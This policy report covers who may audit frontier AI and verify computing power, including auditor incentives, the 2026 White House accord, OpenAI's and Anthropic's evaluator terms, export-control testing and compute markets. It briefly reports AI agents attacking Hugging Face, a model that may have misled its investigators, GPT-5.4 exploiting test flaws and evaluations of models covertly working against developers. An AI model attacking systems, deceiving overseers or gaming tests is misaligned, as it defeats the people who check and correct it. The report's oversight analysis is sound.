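A pooled fund would collect money from many companies, and perhaps governments, and use it to pay auditors. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to audits. Developers would then no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly. But the fees would be voluntary, so a large company that disliked its results could threaten to leave, and the clearinghouse might then hesitate to assign it a strict auditor. Compulsory fees based on revenue or spending on AI development would solve this.

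CalMatters reports that, under California's November 2026 recommendations, the state would consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors. Companies would apparently still pay, because the recommendations also include a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors. In the model, state assignment nearly eliminates the value of pleasing a client, which makes it one of the most powerful changes available. But it would be hard to run well at first, because officials would need to match auditors to systems, protect trade secrets and avoid conflicts of interest, with perhaps only a handful of qualified organisations to choose from. A governor could also press officials to assign a friendly auditor to a favoured company.

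Legislators may consider the idea soon after they return. Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the Assembly speaker has said AI safety rules will be a top priority then.

Donors already fund much of the evaluation work on frontier models. METR's growing income shows that philanthropy can support a serious organisation without client fees. But donations may not keep pace with demand if audits become compulsory, and donors who own shares in AI companies have a financial interest. Donor-funded auditors also still need developers to give them access.

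METR's 2026 investigation of OpenAI shows how much an unpaid evaluator may still depend on the company it evaluates. METR studied how AI agents run by OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the work took six days and used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for its models. METR used one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to review the activity of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

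METR could probably have paid for the credits, which cost about 3% of the contributions it received in 2024. It also depended on OpenAI for the records, which was a bigger problem. It would have needed OpenAI's agreement to analyse the records with another company's model, since that could mean sending confidential material to a competitor.

### Would competing verifiers become lenient?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, defends a system in which government-licensed verifiers compete for developers' business. Fathom has a stake in the outcome because it sponsored SB 813, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government is too slow to keep up with the technology and that industry can't grade its own work. Fathom wants verifiers to test the models themselves against outcomes the government sets, instead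 of just checking the developer's paperwork.

Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects this competition to reward leniency. A verifier that did more than the legal minimum would be slower and more expensive, so developers would go elsewhere. He compares verifiers to the credit-rating agencies that approved risky mortgage investments before 2008. He also argues that penalties tend to be late or small, citing the $745,000 fine that FTX's accountants paid. If the $20 million loss in the earlier example came ten years later, an auditor that discounted future money at 10% a year would value it at about $7.7 million today. The expected loss would then be less than $400,000, far below the $1.5 million gained by keeping the client.

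Fathom's best reply is that a verifier could lose its licence, and with it all its business, if its clients' models failed to meet the required outcomes. That risk should matter more to the verifier than keeping one client. Licensing would also bring rules on conflicts of interest. Fathom criticises OpenAI's plan to let developers hire their own auditors without a government-licensed system. Scholl can answer that the rating agencies had government approval too. The government might also notice poor work on catastrophic risks too late for revoking a licence to help.

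Scholl also argues that customers might not punish a lenient verifier, a point that is harder for Fathom to answer. Someone buying a building usually wants strict fire codes because they could lose the building, but some AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked product with more features because much of the risk falls on other people. The more legal protection a certificate gives a developer, the more valuable a lenient verifier becomes. An early version of SB 813 would have made certification a defence to some lawsuits over harm, but the enacted law gives audits much less weight.

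Random assignment would stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. That is true if every verifier gets an equal share of the work. A state could instead give more work to verifiers whose findings are most often confirmed when another team repeats the audit. Verifiers would then compete for the state's assignments, but the state would need enough repeat audits to tell good verifiers from lucky ones.

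Scholl's argument is stronger for catastrophic risks. Fathom now partly agrees with him, saying that participation should be compulsory for these risks and that a competitive market fits the voluntary tier more naturally. Competition is more likely to work for common harms, such as financial losses from faulty agents, because insurers and regulators could compare verifiers' records.

### Grading independence

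Most rules treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on three questions:

1. **Who controls the auditor?** A self-review scores lowest, followed by another team in the same company and a separate organisation that the auditee pays. An auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access rights, scores highest.
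2. **Does the auditor's AI share technology with the system it is checking?** An AI reviewer built on the same model may miss the same faults.
3. **Could anyone have altered the evidence?** The agent's own account scores lowest, and records that even the company running the agent couldn't have faked score highest.

The lowest of the three scores becomes the overall grade, so an auditor paid by the auditee can never get the top grade, however good its evidence. In a calculation based on this approach, a conventional internal audit of an AI agent found only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the key inputs instead of measuring them, so the figure illustrates how shared weaknesses can add up but doesn't estimate how real audits perform.

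A buyer would learn much more from grades than from the word "independent". But the scale for control of the auditor leaves out some of the pressures in the incentive model, so a firm that gets 80% of its income from one developer could score the same as a firm with 500 clients. A certificate should also list all three scores, because a buyer can't tell from the overall grade which weakness caused it.

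METR's OpenAI investigation would probably score 2 for control, because METR is a separate organisation but had no enforceable right of access. It would score 0 for shared technology wherever it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, and its overall grade would also be 0. If METR's staff had rechecked every important finding by hand, the score for shared technology could have risen to 3, but the overall grade would probably have risen only to 1, because OpenAI presumably controlled the records.

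## How auditors are chosen where no regulator oversees the market

OpenAI chose METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and no public agency had to approve the choice. California has yet to designate its first IVO and Congress hasn't passed the FRONTIER Act, so private parties in the United States decide which auditors are good enough to examine the most capable models. Five arrangements can partly substitute for a regulator.

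| Who decides | How an auditor gets in | How anyone checks its later work | Who can punish a bad auditor, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner that licenses a mark | It passes the owner's test, such as a supervised audit | The owner reviews evidence or retests products | The owner can stop it from auditing under the mark |
| Professional body with a code | Its staff pass an exam and accept the code | The body investigates complaints and may review files | The body can discipline or expel members |
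| Other evaluators, through peer review | It publishes work that they respect | They criticise or repeat its tests | Nobody formally, but others can damage its reputation |
| Buyer or insurer with an approved list | It meets the list owner's terms | The list owner sees claims and incidents | The list owner can refuse its certificates |
| The auditee | It negotiates a contract | The auditee reads the report | The auditee can end the contract or cut off access |

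A punishment hurts an auditor more when the punisher controls more of the auditor's work. A firm that earns 5% of its income under one scheme can easily survive expulsion, but one that earns 80% there may have to close. The auditee can also use its power against a strict auditor.

One advantage of voluntary audits is that the company is more likely to cooperate. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. Assessors then struggle to win support for deeper changes. Engineers may also speak more frankly to an auditor their company wanted.

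### Entry rules in private AI schemes

AIUC admits a firm such as Sensiba to AIUC-1 after watching it carry out an audit, and then has two ways to control it. AIUC signs the certificates, so it can reject an auditor's evidence in one case without expelling the firm. It also tests agents itself, and if an agent fails badly after an auditor has found its safeguards in order, AIUC has some reason to doubt the auditor's work. But no outside body appears to supervise AIUC, and it could still keep a poor auditor that brings in many clients.

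ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes audit criteria for AI systems, certifies individual auditors. Candidates study its criteria, pass an exam and accept a code of ethics. ForHumanity also bars firms from auditing clients they helped prepare for an audit. An auditor who lost the ForHumanity title could still work under another standard, so losing it matters only if customers ask for it.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will use AEF-1 to disclose the conditions of its current work at OpenAI, rather than to qualify for that work. The announcement doesn't mention anyone who will check Transluce's account, although OpenAI's staff would know if it was false.

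Peer review works only if reports contain enough detail for another evaluator to find mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model at first seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When METR's reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws in the test, the estimate fell to about six hours. A careless evaluator could have published the first number, and readers without the test records could not have detected the error. OpenAI recommends that reports describe such checks, along with the tools and computing budget the model had, but it sets no conditions for who may evaluate.

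### What enforced private rules in the past

Private rules have lasted when someone with money at stake enforced them. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began testing electrical products in Chicago in the 1890s with fire insurers' support. Manufacturers paid UL, much as AI companies pay auditors, but insurers bore much of the cost when a faulty product started a fire. Insurers could charge more for a building with untested equipment, or refuse to cover it. UL also kept inspecting factories, and a manufacturer could lose the label if its products got worse. Cities later required tested equipment in their electrical codes, which gave the private label some legal force.

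The Chicago Board of Trade had less success with grain. In the 1850s it set grades for wheat so that merchants could trade grain they hadn't seen, and a state charter in 1859 made its inspectors' certificates binding on its members. A merchant who cheated risked expulsion from the city's main grain market. But a few warehouse owners controlled most of the storage and resisted inspection, and farmers complained about unfair grading. Illinois put state inspectors in charge of grading in 1871.

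Audits of frontier models are closer to the grain case, because a few developers control access to the models and no insurer can stop them from releasing one. Audits of AI agents for business may be closer to the electrical case, because buyers can refuse agents that have no certificate, and AIUC, as an insurer, has money at stake.

### The White House accord

The leading developers made a joint promise of outside audits at the White House on September 29, 2026. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company would do four things:

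1. Monitor its models during training and use, for example to make sure that they don't hack other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that this monitoring works.
3. "Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that it sets no qualifications, independence standards or testing methods for auditors, doesn't require companies to publish the results, and puts no federal agency in charge. A company could hire a firm with no AI experience, keep the firm's report secret and still claim to have complied. The board committee could demand a better auditor only if its members recognised that the current one was poor.

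At a December 3 meeting with US administration officials, the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The auditors could therefore start a month before the companies settle the standards for the controls the auditors are supposed to check.

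The new wording may also cause confusion. The accord allowed a company to "partner with" an evaluator, whereas the December statement refers to hiring an auditor. METR takes no money from AI companies, so they cannot hire it in the usual sense. Officials may not have intended any change, but without a supervising agency, each company can decide whether its existing arrangements are enough.

The Standard's report names no auditor for Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, signed the accord for xAI. A company that started looking after the meeting would have had four weeks to choose an auditor and agree on access. The small evaluators are already busy at OpenAI and Anthropic, so such a company would probably turn to a large accounting or consulting firm.

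### OpenAI's terms for its evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on November 16. It linked them to its commitments under the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Their tasks are quite different:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may interview |
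| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

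*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI was therefore writing rules for its own auditors. That isn't always harmful, since delaying publication can stop criminals from exploiting a weakness, but a scheme owner or regulator would normally write such rules.

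Transluce has described its contract with OpenAI in unusual detail. Its staff get six weeks at OpenAI's offices, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. OpenAI pays for computing and equipment but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints.

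Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes the rules on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

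An employee might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo could not access the logs, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. That would be a useful warning, but much less useful than knowing that the system had been off.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about it. Readers could not know what, if anything, those teams had objected to. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for the right to describe restrictions, which at least lets readers judge how much weight to give a report.

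Critics compare the terms with a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI into the conversation before continuing, so an employee with bad news would have good reason to stay silent.

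OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. The criticism is still fair, because Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each assessor. Different terms make the assessors' reports harder to compare, though evaluators with different tasks need different access.

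thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly meet the White House accord but points out that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo's work on detecting misbehaviour is close to what the accord describes. METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's monitoring may be closer still, but the two had yet to agree on its scope when OpenAI announced it.

### Anthropic's choices and the researchers' letter

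Anthropic has given METR broader access than OpenAI has, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and had begun early talks with Hugging Face by October. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise in frontier models and in how tests of them can go wrong. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

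The AI Evaluator Forum, which organised the September letter from researchers and evaluators, sets a stricter test. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) requires that a frontier AI company not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that the evaluator not accept any reward that depends on its findings. The signers also want companies to let evaluators reveal where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

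Accenture shows how the two tests differ. It earns about $70 billion a year and could easily absorb the loss of Anthropic as a client, so it probably meets Anthropic's condition on financial dependence. But Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter rules out. The letter's test is better here because a damaging report on Anthropic's models could hurt Accenture's sales, however large Accenture is.

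An evaluator that hopes to be bought by an AI company has a reason to please that company. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. The letter bars ownership by an AI company but doesn't specifically mention takeover talks. It could also require evaluators to disclose any such talks from the past two years.

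METR has the strongest claim to financial independence, because it says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. Using several evaluators with different backers helps, since one group's friendships are unlikely to bias them all.

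The letter has no enforcement mechanism. Its conditions apply to AI companies, and the signers didn't promise to turn down work that doesn't meet them. If they refused such work, they might have considerable power, because a developer that wants a credible evaluation has only a few groups to choose from. But a boycott would reduce outside scrutiny of the models while it lasted, and one respected group could break it by accepting weaker terms.

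### Brokers who steer companies to auditors

Companies that want an audit of ordinary business AI often find their auditor through a broker. Compliance-software firms such as Vanta and Drata sell tools that collect evidence for certifications including ISO/IEC 42001, and they introduce customers to auditors who know the software. Consultants who prepare companies for an audit also introduce them to auditors. These introductions can save time and money because the auditor receives well-organised evidence in a familiar format.

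A broker can earn a subscription or consulting fee from the company, a referral fee from the auditor, or a margin on a package that includes the audit. These sums are rarely public. A company that pays $25,000 for a package may not know whether the auditor gets $15,000 of it or $5,000, and the smaller amount would pay for far less checking.

Brokers can also make leniency more profitable. Suppose a broker sends an auditor 100 clients a year, each paying $10,000. If the auditor fails one client, it risks losing a $10,000 fee. But if the broker's customers complain and the broker switches to a more lenient auditor, the first auditor loses $1 million a year. An auditor could have hundreds of clients, none of them important to its income, and still depend heavily on one broker.

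Nobody admits brokers to the market or routinely checks them. The existing rules mostly apply to the auditors:

- **Accountants.** The AICPA's code requires an accountant who pays a referral fee to tell the client. California's accountancy law generally bans accountants from paying to obtain clients at all.
- **Certification bodies.** ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars them from marketing their work as linked to a consultancy's. They must also act if a consultant claims that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular certifier. It is less clear how this applies to software firms that don't give advice.
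- **California's register.** A broker that resells covered audits would apparently need to register from 2029, but one that only makes introductions probably would not.

A company can protect itself by asking how much the broker earns from the recommendation and how many of the auditor's clients the broker supplies. It should also sign the contract directly with the auditor. But a company that wants only a quick certificate has no reason to ask, so customers who rely on the certificate would need to demand these answers.

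### How to recognise a self-appointed accreditor

In the United States, no general law reserves the word "accredited" for bodies with government recognition. If customers ask a certificate seller who accredited it, the seller can therefore set up a second organisation with an official-sounding name. The new organisation publishes some criteria, accredits the seller and adds it to an online directory. Other certifiers may then pay to join, which gives them a reason to defend the accreditor's reputation too.

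Such a body need not be dishonest. A new field may need tests before the national accreditation bodies have developed any, and AIUC approves auditors under its own scheme without claiming to be a national accreditation body. The danger is that buyers will mistake a private body's approval for formal accreditation. If an accreditor doesn't belong to the international mutual recognition arrangement, a buyer should look for several warning signs:

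- It shares owners, directors or an address with the certifiers it accredits.
- It sells them training or consultancy.
- It grants accreditation without watching an audit.
- It has never publicly refused, suspended or expelled anyone.
- It has no complaints procedure that people outside it control.

A new accreditor with five members may have had no reason to expel any of them, so the absence of expulsions means little at first. Shared ownership is a much more serious problem, because an accreditor with the same owners as a certifier would lose money by punishing it, and no higher authority could step in.

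## Who may certify or broker computing power

Someone buying AI computing power may want to know how powerful a chip is, whether a seller has the 1,000 chips it offers to rent, or what a fair price would be. US export controls, which restrict sales of powerful AI chips to China, set detailed rules on whose assessment of a chip's power counts. Answers to the other two questions mostly come from private companies that no regulator has vetted for the job.

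| Statement | Who may make it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A chip is too weak to need the strictest export controls | Mainly designers, foundries and packaging companies that meet US government conditions | In force |
| A chip bound for China matches its export application | A US laboratory that meets published criteria | In force |
| Computing capacity is available to rent | Any seller or broker | An existing market, with no special entry rule identified |
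| Chips rent for a certain price per hour | Any index provider, though an exchange must justify using its index for futures | Indexes exist, and regulators are studying the futures |
| A developer may use a certain amount of computation | Probably a public authority | Proposed |
| A cloud customer used a certain amount of computation | The cloud provider | Proposed, though some checks on customers' identity are in force |

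### Designers and packagers whose word counts

A chip designer usually pays a foundry to make its chips. The foundry or a separate packaging company then mounts one or more pieces of silicon, called dies, in the finished product. A front company for a banned Chinese buyer could lie about how powerful the product will be, and its contract might keep the foundry from examining the design closely enough to detect the lie.

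The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), known as the foundry rule, therefore presumes the worst. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, treats any processor made with a 16/14-nanometre or finer process as a restricted data-centre chip unless one of three things is true:

1. The designer is on the bureau's approved list or has a temporary status called "authorized".
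2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other restricted countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on a second approved list attests to the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that most powerful AI chips use, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

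The estimated transistor count is the area of each die multiplied by the number of transistors the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. A 280-square-millimetre die at 100 million transistors per square millimetre counts as 28 billion, which is under the limit, but two in one package count as 56 billion. The packager's statement therefore matters, because a foundry that ships bare dies can't be sure how many will end up in each product.

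The first lists named 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing, and 24 packaging companies. Others can apply under the conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved “OSAT” companies list* (2025) ("OSAT" is the industry's term for outside packaging and testing companies). An applicant must have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so. Neither it nor its ultimate parent may have its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. A committee of several government agencies then considers the applicant's:

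- record of supplying appropriate users
- compliance with US export controls
- ability to prevent misuse and diversion of computing resources
- relationships with US and foreign companies
- home country's export controls

The committee may also want to inspect the applicant's site. Applicants don't need a minimum number of years in business. Approval has no fixed term, but a listed company must report material changes, and the government can suspend or revoke its listing. A rejected company can apply again.

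This is a form of designation, but the committee mostly judges whether a company is honest and has good internal controls, rather than whether it can measure accurately, as it would for an AI auditor. That makes sense when the measurement is simple multiplication. An approved designer is also not independent, because it vouches for its own product. The government is relying on a company like Nvidia having far more to lose from being caught in a lie than it could gain from one disguised order.

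#### The temporary route and the November changes

"Authorized" status lets a designer skip the committee temporarily. To qualify, the designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a country the bureau considers lower-risk, and it cannot have a parent company in China, Macau or another embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to the bureau every quarter.

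This route was due to narrow in April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, partly to give the bureau more time to process applications. After that, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days. A designer that applied on the last day would need approval by the end of June 2027 to keep the status. The bureau estimated that the extension would lead to 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

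A rule that took effect on November 19 made packagers' and foundries' statements less useful. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), their transistor counts generally no longer suffice if the designer or its parent is in one of many higher-risk countries, which now include Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. Instead, the designer itself must be approved or authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so any that lack full approval face immediate disruption.

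### Laboratories that test chips bound for China

Until January 2026, the United States generally refused licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below certain limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. Among other conditions, an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the country and certify that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated in its application.

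The laboratory must meet three criteria:

- **Location and control.** It must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. No company from China, Macau or another embargoed country may control it.
- **Independence.** It may not have a financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the deal, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee.
- **Expertise.** It must be able to confirm the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and speed of connection to other chips.

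Under the rule, the exporter picks a laboratory that it believes qualifies and gives the bureau the laboratory's name and address. The laboratory doesn't have to apply to the government, hold accreditation as a testing laboratory or have any particular amount of experience. The bureau can revoke the laboratory's qualification "at any time and for any reason", and the rule provides no appeal. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another. A laboratory can therefore qualify even more easily than an auditor can join California's register of AI auditors, and it can be removed more easily too.

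Light entry rules are more defensible here than for AI audits, because a second laboratory can test the same chip and should get nearly the same numbers. The bureau says it will routinely check exporters' certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. But the exporter still chooses and pays the laboratory. Very few companies make such chips, so a laboratory could easily depend on one of them for most of its work in this area, and the ban on financial stakes doesn't prevent that.

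The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself, which stops the exporter from handing over only compliant chips. But the rule sets no sample size. If 2% of the chips in a large shipment were more powerful than declared, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 36% of the time, and a sample of 200 would do so less than 2% of the time. Two laboratories could therefore issue identical certificates after testing very different numbers of chips.

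The government has also overstated what the tests cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release that they verify the product's "performance and security", but the criteria and the required certificate cover only technical capabilities. A certificate doesn't show whether a chip has hidden weaknesses or who will use it in China. For information about users, the bureau relies on the exporter's own certifications and the buyer's procedures for checking its customers.

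There has been little chance to see how well the laboratories perform. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). A limited number had arrived by late August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Exporters give the laboratory's name to the bureau, but the rule creates no public list, so outsiders cannot easily learn who did the testing.

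### Brokers, price indexes and futures

Companies that need computing power for a few days or months often rent it. A spot broker matches them with a data centre that has spare chips, and earns a commission or resells the capacity at a higher price. An index provider collects rental prices and publishes an average. A compute future is a contract whose value depends on the level of such an index on a future date.

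Suppose a start-up expects to need 100,000 chip-hours in March and buys futures at $2.50 an hour. If the index rises to $3, the start-up gains $50,000, which roughly covers the extra rent. If no chips are available in March, the futures still pay only cash.

Several exchanges want to sell compute derivatives contracts. Larsen, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*, cite plans that Intercontinental Exchange and Architect Financial Technologies announced in May. CME Group also has its own plans. In August, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked the public how it should treat these contracts. Its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) proposes no rules, and comments closed on October 20.

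The commission's main worry is that nobody can see most of the market. It understands that private deals account for most of the economic value, and that prices vary dramatically with the provider, region and type of contract. Its questions include:

- What share of deals happen at published prices, and has anyone independently verified the data?
- Should it allow futures that settle against prices it may be unable to observe or verify?
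- Does any existing index meet its standards for reliability?
- Should exchanges have to share information with every provider whose prices feed an index?

The commission also asks how to stop a computing provider from manipulating an index that relies on the provider's own advertised prices. For example, a large cloud company might hold futures on 10 million chip-hours, and its advertised price might make up a fifth of the index. If it raised that price by 50 cents, the index would rise by 10 cents and its futures would gain $1 million. It might lose little business, because most of its customers could be on private contracts at other prices. The commission also asks about subtler methods, such as moving capacity from one trading venue to another or refusing to trade while the index provider is collecting prices.

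#### Who has to register

People who would sell compute futures face much stricter entry rules than chip brokers do. An exchange must have the commission's designation and comply with 23 core principles, one of which bars it from listing contracts that are easy to manipulate. Brokers who take customers' orders for futures must generally register with the commission and join the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body. Their sales staff must normally pass an exam but need no minimum experience in the business.

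The commission's request doesn't identify any registration or experience rule for brokers of physical capacity. US commodities law generally doesn't require spot brokers to register, although it prohibits fraud and manipulation. It also generally exempts contracts for later delivery if the parties intend to deliver, so a broker can probably arrange a reservation for next year without becoming a futures broker. The request doesn't identify an entry test for index providers either, but they face an indirect check because the exchange has to show that the index is a sound basis for settlement.

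A broker's statement that 1,000 chips are available is only as reliable as the broker, and it can mislead even if nobody lies. If a data centre offers the same 1,000 chips through three brokers, a buyer who adds up their lists will count 3,000. The buyer can ask whether the broker owns the capacity or has a written right to sell it, run a short test on the actual machines, and hold back most of the payment until the machines pass. A registration rule would make it easier to find a dishonest broker afterwards, but buyers would still need all of these checks.

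### Tradable allowances for computation

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes adapting the system that many governments use to limit carbon emissions. In a simple version, a regulator would limit AI computation to 10<sup>27</sup> operations a year and issue 1,000 allowances for 10<sup>24</sup> operations each. A developer that received 100 allowances but needed only 80 could sell the other 20, which would reward it for using computation efficiently. No such allowances are currently for sale.

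Issuing the allowances would be the easier part. A cap works only if somebody controls the total, so the sole issuer would almost certainly have to be a public authority or a body acting for one. Rules for competing private issuers would then be unnecessary.

Somebody would also have to check how much computation each developer used. A developer with 100 allowances that used 80 but reported using 70 could sell 30 instead of 20, so it would have a financial reason to hire a careless checker. The European Union's carbon market deals with this problem by requiring companies to have accredited verifiers check their emissions reports. A market in computation would need a similar rule about who may check reports. It would also need an agreed way to count operations, since chips can do many more low-precision operations than high-precision ones in the same time.

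### Cloud providers as verifiers

Cloud companies are obvious candidates to do this checking because they already record which customers use which chips and for how long. Lennart Heim, Tim Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments should use these companies to keep records, verify customers' activities and help enforce AI rules.

A provider could certify some facts without looking at a customer's code or data. If a customer rents 10,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can do at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the rental can't exceed about 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The provider could therefore certify that the rental was too small to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the FRONTIER Act. But it couldn't rule out that the customer had rented more chips elsewhere, and it would have nothing to report about a developer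 that owns its data centres.

Independence would be a bigger problem. A cloud provider earns far more from a large AI developer than most auditors will, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop AI or invest in companies that do. A provider would struggle to qualify to audit a major customer under California's independence rules for AI auditors. It would be safer to treat the provider's records as evidence and have someone else check them.

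The November export rule already uses data centres in a more limited way. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies, or others from embargoed countries, access to more than the computing power of roughly 760 H200s. As Holland & Knight explain, the exporter must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from those countries owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the government presumes that the exporter knew about the restricted use. National Law Review reports that access through an intermediary also counts, so placing a broker between the data centre and the real customer doesn't avoid the licence requirement.

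These checks cover who the customer is, not how much computation it uses or what it is training. The data centre does them itself, without first having to qualify as an independent verifier. The same rule also abolished a programme that let the government approve data centres in advance, the closest US export controls had come to an entry test for them.

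## Evidence on the reliability of AI audits

An auditor's false-pass rate is the share of bad systems it passes, and its false-fail rate is the share of good systems it fails. Calculating either rate requires knowing which systems were bad, which usually takes a later accident or a much more thorough examination. Without that knowledge, researchers can still measure how often two auditors agree about the same systems.

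Two auditors who pass most systems can agree often by chance alone. If each passed 90% of systems at random, they would agree 82% of the time, because both would pass 81% of the systems and both would fail 1%. Statisticians therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Two auditors who each passed 90% of systems and agreed on 91% of them would have a kappa of only 0.5.

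Auditors may also agree because they miss the same faults, as AI reviewers that share a model tend to do. If two auditors each miss a fifth of all faults, both will miss 4% of faults if their misses are unrelated, and 12% if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Human teams have a similar problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a software experiment in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict.

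### What a pass means depends on who applies

The chance that a certified system is bad depends on the auditor's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of bad systems among those that apply for certification. A buyer who knows only the error rates can't calculate that chance.

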